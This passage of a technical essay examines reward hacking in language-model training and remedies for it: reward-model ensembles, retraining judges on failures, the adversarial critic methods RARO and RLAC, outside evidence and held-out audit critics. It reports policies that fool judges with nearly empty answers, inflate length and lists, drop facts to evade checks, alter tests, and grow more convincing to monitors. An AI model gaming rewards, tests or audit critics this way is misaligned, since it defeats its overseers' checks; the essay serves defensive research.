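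Another test paired each story with a copy whose words were in random order. Every judge could tell the two apart when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, both untrained models passed, but every trained judge failed, and one preferred the scrambled copy 87 percent of the time. A badly worded question may therefore be a greater danger for a coherence critic than a preference for predictable text.

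*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a fluency judge not to penalize informal or unusual prose that is grammatical and easy to read. But instructions don't always have much effect. When Yue and Vance told Qwen3.5-9B to accept only answers it was certain of, its rejection rate for right answers rose by less than two percentage points.

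A recommended check before training is to count a judge's rejections separately for each kind of question. For a coherence critic, a developer could collect good answers in dialect, verse and dense technical prose and see whether the critic rejects most of any one kind. The sample needs enough examples of each kind to reveal even rare rejections, since Llama stopped answering most questions in one category after four rejections among 750 questions.

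## Ways to make a critic's errors differ

Counting a critic's rejections before training shows where it errs, but doesn't make its errors differ from the reward model's. Two models can share errors because developers built them from the same base model, trained them on the same comparisons or gave them the same incomplete evidence. The policy makes the problem worse by learning to write whatever both models accept. Researchers have tested remedies for each of these causes, but no tested remedy removes them all.

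### Combining several scorers

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for doing so. For scores R₁ to Rₖ from k models, the rules are:

mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k

worst case: the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance of R₁, …, Rₖ

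Suppose five reward models each give a good answer 2 points. One of them gives a gibberish answer 8 points, and the other four give it 1. The gibberish has a mean score of 2.4, so the first rule ranks it above the good answer. Its worst-case score is 1, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is −1.52, so the other two rules rank the good answer first. But if the five models give the gibberish 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 points, its scores under the three rules are 8, 7 and 7.8, and all three rank it first.

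Coste and colleagues largely repeated Gao and colleagues' 2022 design, using a 7-billion-parameter gold-standard judge and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five small reward models on identical data with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In half of the comparison, they also flipped 25 percent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human graders.

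In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither the worst-case rule nor the uncertainty-weighted rule led to overoptimization, but taking the mean did when some labels were wrong. Compared with the average single model, combining scores raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and by up to about 75 percent when some were wrong.

Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO developed. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered performance considerably. The extra reward models therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before its answers got worse.

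The worst-case rule works as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. Training the models with different seeds makes that more likely when the overrating is an accident of one training run. It doesn't help against a flaw in the preference labels, because every model learns from the same labels. The experiment could not reveal such a flaw, since the labels came from the same gold-standard judge that decided which answers were good.

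### What a different seed changes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and asked whether it matters at what point the models' training diverges. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned five reward models from each version for each task, giving 25 per task and size.

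At the largest size, the 25 models performed similarly in ordinary tests, predicting preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4 percent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning changed the policy's answers, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

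Groups of five models with different pretraining seeds worked better than groups that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original policy in 90 percent of cases with different pretraining seeds, 87.3 percent with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3 percent with a single model. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score eventually fell in many runs with different fine-tuning seeds, but with different pretraining seeds it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size. Using different pretraining seeds removes errors that come from a single pretraining run, but a developer has to do several pretraining runs.

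Combining the scores also requires a common zero point, which reward models lack. If one model scored every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others did, the worst-case rule would use that model's score every time. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small multiple of

(score of preferred answer + score of rejected answer)²

to the quantity that training minimizes, which pulls each pair's scores towards zero. Even so, the worst-case rule did worse than the alternatives in their experiments, and the simple mean was usually among the best. The choice of rule seems to matter less than how different the models are.

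Some errors survived every change of seed. In one example, a single reward model approved an off-topic reply and the rest of the group outvoted it. In another, all the models approved a long reply that did not answer the user. Training then amplified the features that all the models overrated:

- The share of an assistant's answers containing lists rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to roughly half.
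- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the original text.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave the reward model fewer claims to mark as wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the models disagree mainly about borderline answers. Far from the training data, the models may all extrapolate in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Strings like "dhdhdhdh" are very far from the training data, so disagreement may not expose them. Each model's errors also stay the same throughout training, so the policy can learn them, unlike the random errors of the simulated monitors in Wong and colleagues' study.

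Later research has done more to reduce the compute this remedy needs than to remove the shared errors. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy parts of a network into eight "experts", train them together on preferences, and average their weights into a single model that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, policies trained against the merged model generally had higher gold scores than those trained with the three rules of Coste and colleagues. Gold scores under the merged model still fell after their peak, but they ended well above those of a policy trained with one ordinary reward model.

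The reward models in that comparison were weak, and the merged ones chose the preferred answer in only 54 to 61 percent of test pairs. The gold-standard judge was also trained on the same preference data, so its scores could miss a flaw that came from the data. Stronger judges do not avoid the problem. Yue and Vance's panel repeated nearly all of its members' false alarms about former capitals.

### Retraining on known failures

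A developer can also collect answers that a critic wrongly accepts, label them as bad and retrain the critic on them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after finding that many LLM judges accepted answers with almost no content, even when given the correct answer for comparison.

The researchers started with an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. They had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

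To test the judges, they submitted ten nearly empty answers to questions from five benchmarks. None of the ten appeared in the new training examples. The table's last column gives the judges' agreement with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | False passes, average | False passes, worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
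| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 7B, trained on the original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| 7B, trained with the 20,000 failures added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| 32B, trained with the 20,000 failures added | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

The new examples greatly reduced the worst case without making the 7B judge noticeably less accurate on ordinary answers, but most of the improvement in the average came from the original examples. Qwen2.5-72B supplied the verdicts in those original examples, yet the 7B judge mostly avoided the larger model's severe weakness. Evidently, distillation doesn't pass on all of a judge's errors, though it can pass on some.

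These results bear on Karpathy's objection that a retrained judge will just have new failures. The retrained models rejected phrases they had never seen in training, so they had learned to recognize a type of bad answer, and a developer does not have to find every example of it. But the test covered only that type. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work other patterns, such as phrases at the end of a solution that suggest the writer has checked it.

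They also showed that a program can find new failures by searching for phrases whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) are close to those of phrases known to fool a judge. One phrase found this way made GPT-4o accept 16.1 percent of empty answers to school mathematics problems. A developer could use this kind of search to collect more training examples.

Karpathy's objection still applies when a policy is trained against the critic. The rates in the table come from fixed phrases, and a policy would keep searching for others. Retraining the critic corrects particular errors that it may share with the reward model, but it doesn't remove the common base model or data that produced them. The two models will also share the next error from that source until someone finds it.

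### A critic that keeps learning

A critic trained alongside the policy can respond to new kinds of nonsense as they appear. It needs correct labels for answers that no one has read, however. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, get these labels from a collection of expert answers. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), repeats four steps:

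1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question that an expert has already answered.
2. The critic compares each of them with the expert's answer, reasons about the pair, and either names the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. On the mathematics tasks, the critic earns 1 point for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 point if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
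4. GRPO updates both the policy and the critic.

The label is always correct because the program knows which answer came from the expert. The tie option keeps the reward from becoming random as the policy improves. If the two answers are equally good, a critic that has to choose can only guess, and earns 0.5 on average. With the values above, a critic that can declare a tie earns more by doing so whenever its confidence in the better choice is below 55 percent. In one set of runs, the critic settled on a tie in about 70 percent of its verdicts.

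Cai and colleagues derive a simpler version of the method from the formula for the policy that training with a KL penalty would eventually reach. They look for the reward r that would make this policy most likely to give the expert answers. The direction in which to change the critic's parameters is

(1/β) × [average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the policy's answers]

where ∇r is the direction that most increases the reward of an answer. The update raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for whatever the policy currently writes. If the policy begins to produce a new kind of nonsense, that nonsense enters the second average at once, and its reward starts to fall. When the policy's answers match the expert ones, the two averages cancel.

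RARO did best among the methods Cai and colleagues tested that need no answer checker. It did almost as well as training with a perfect checker on an arithmetic puzzle, but not on general mathematics.

| Task | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Training with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5B model | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7B model | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
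| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B model | 5.9% | 25.0% | not available |

GPT-5 judged the poems, so the last row depends on another model's taste.

RARO seems to contradict the evidence on shared errors, because it uses a single language model as both policy and critic. In a mathematics test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using separate models for the two roles lowered accuracy from 41.3 to 39.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The critic could compare every answer with an expert's and learned from labels that were always right, which may matter more than having separate weights. RARO gives the critic evidence that the policy did not produce and keeps training it, but the critic and policy still share a base model.

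Training the policy and critic against each other can also become unstable. When the critic learned only from recent answers, it lost the ability to detect earlier tricks, and the policy started using them again. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward swung widely. Eventually the critic labelled every pair a tie, and the policy stopped learning. Cai and colleagues prevented this by drawing half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all earlier answers. Without the store, accuracy on the same mathematics test was only 35.4 percent.

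The cycling is also evidence about Karpathy's objection, because the policy in these runs returned to a fixed set of tricks instead of continually finding new ones. A critic with a record of them therefore had an advantage. Cai and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and a larger policy might have more tricks available. With poems, both models' rewards swung up and down even with the store, although quality tended to rise. These swings are a concern for a coherence critic, because poems are closer than mathematics problems to the open-ended writing it would have to judge.

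RARO took 15 to 32 percent more time per step than training against a perfect checker, and it needed more steps. A more basic limit is that every training question needs an expert answer. The critic also learns to recognize expert writing, not whether an answer makes sense, so a plain, coherent answer can lose to an elegant one. The policy will copy any bad habits the experts have.

### Naming a fault for an outside check

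A critic can also learn from a check that covers one small part of an answer. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, the critic names the fault it rates most likely, and an outside validator checks whether it is real. The validator used Wikipedia for facts in biographies and test cases for programs. The critic earns 1 point if the fault is real, and otherwise the policy earns the point.

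The method rests on a simple identity. Let R(answer, check) be 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. An answer passes every check exactly when its lowest result is 1, so the policy only has to do well on the check it is most likely to fail. Training therefore seeks

the policy that maximizes, against the critic that minimizes, the average of R(answer, check named by the critic)

This method is equivalent to running every possible check only if the critic always finds a failing check when one exists. Real critics sometimes miss them, but the method runs far fewer checks.

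The policy wrote ten versions of each biography, and the critic proposed four faults per version. Both models then trained on pairs of good and bad examples with direct preference optimization, which makes the better example in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In eight-sentence biographies, an 8-billion-parameter model initially got 65.3 percent of its facts right. That share rose to 72.3 percent with an ordinary reward model, 86.7 percent with a method that checks every fact, and 88.9 percent with RLAC. RLAC used about 77,000 checks, while the exhaustive method used 439,000. The test covered biographies of only 50 people, so the reduction in checks is more convincing than the small lead in accuracy.

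Wu and colleagues also tested one version with a frozen critic and another in which the critic received random verdicts from the validator. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, including the number of facts per biography.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
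| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training with the frozen critic gave the highest share of correct facts, partly because the policy learned to state fewer facts. With a critic that kept learning, the policy stated more correct facts than before training. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39 percent. The resulting policies differed little, solving 92.1 and 93.3 percent of problems on one benchmark.

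Training was stable after a weak start. The 8-billion-parameter model's share of correct facts first fell from 65.3 to 64.1 percent because the untrained critic often named minor or imaginary faults. The random verdicts show a more serious danger, since they left the policy slightly worse than no training.

The validator removes errors that come from false information the critic learned, but only when the critic raises an objection. The policy and the critic started as copies of the same model. If both had learned the wrong birthplace for a singer, the critic would be unlikely to flag it, and the validator would then never look it up. The exhaustive method avoids this problem. Sampling several objections and rewarding the correct ones may help the critic find such errors, but does not guarantee it.

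A coherence critic could quote two sentences that it flags as contradictory, and a person or another model could judge only that pair. This would help with text such as a condolence letter, whose coherence can't be checked against Wikipedia or test cases. Judging the pair is easier than judging whether a whole page makes sense, and a false alarm would be easy to dismiss. Unreadable strings would need a different check because they contain no claims to compare.

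### Evidence from outside the models

Both RARO and RLAC depend on information that neither the policy nor the critic wrote. A developer can also give such information to an ordinary critic. In Kumar and colleagues' study, for example, giving judges source documents improved them far more than using a stronger model did. Such information removes errors that the policy and critic share because both lack the same fact, even if they have the same weights.

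A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. All the judges in Zhao and colleagues' test had one, and many still accepted nearly empty answers. Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false pass rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics than for general reasoning. When Qwen2.5-72B could see only the answer and the reference, its false pass rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on school math problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions. For general reasoning, the judge also often needs the question to understand what counts as a correct answer. A reference is even less useful for open-ended writing.

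Running a program provides evidence about its behaviour that persuasive text cannot change. But the policy must not be able to alter the tests, as it could in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. The tests also have to cover the cases that matter, because an incorrect program can pass a poor set of tests.

For a letter or a story, the best outside evidence is usually a human reader's judgment. People are too slow to read every answer but can read enough to notice a common fault. If 1 percent of answers are nonsensical, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one.

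The reward model's scores can make this reading more efficient. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are nonsensical and all 10 are among the 100 with the highest scores. A person who reads 30 answers chosen at random from the whole batch has about a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. Choosing the 30 at random from the top 100 raises the chance to about 98 percent. Some of the sample should still come from the rest of the batch, because not every fault raises the score.

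People also make mistakes. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent among people who compare answers, though judging whether one answer makes sense should usually be easier than choosing between two reasonable ones. Human errors do less damage if they are random. If the graders who judge the samples also produced the original preference data, they may miss the same problems again.

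### A critic kept out of training

A developer can keep a second critic only for audits. Its verdicts never affect the reward, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for fooling it. The developer periodically runs the audit critic on samples from the policy and looks for answers that it rejects but the training critic accepts.

An audit critic should, where possible, have a different base model and different training data from the reward model it checks. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the smaller reward models used to train the policies, and also with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. The evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. The large reward model had probably overrated some of the same answers as the smaller ones because they shared training data.

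The auditing critic can also have better evidence, because it reads few answers. Auditing 1,000 answers every 50 steps of a 400-step run requires only 8,000 verdicts, so the developer can look up sources or write a careful reference for some of the prompts. People can then read the answers on which the two critics disagree. They should also read some that both accept, since an error that both critics share won't show up as a disagreement.

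Keeping a critic out of training does not fully protect it. In the studies by Zhou and by Wong and colleagues, judges that had no influence on the reward also became less accurate as the policy learned to fool another judge. A rise in the audit critic's rejections is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a fall may mean only that the policy's errors have become more convincing, as happened in Zhou's experiment.

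The audit critic also loses some of its independence each time a developer acts on its verdicts. Choosing the best of several finished runs is a form of best-of-n sampling, for which Coste and colleagues give the divergence as

log n − (n − 1)/n

For ten runs this is about 1.4, so choosing the run that the audit critic scores highest changes the distribution of answers by at most that much, compared with choosing a run at random. That is very small compared with the divergences of up to 150 in most of their PPO runs. The pressure grows if the developer also rewrites the training critic's prompt after every audit and keeps only the changes that improve the audit critic's scores. After enough rounds, the developer needs a new audit critic, or new human labels to test the old one.
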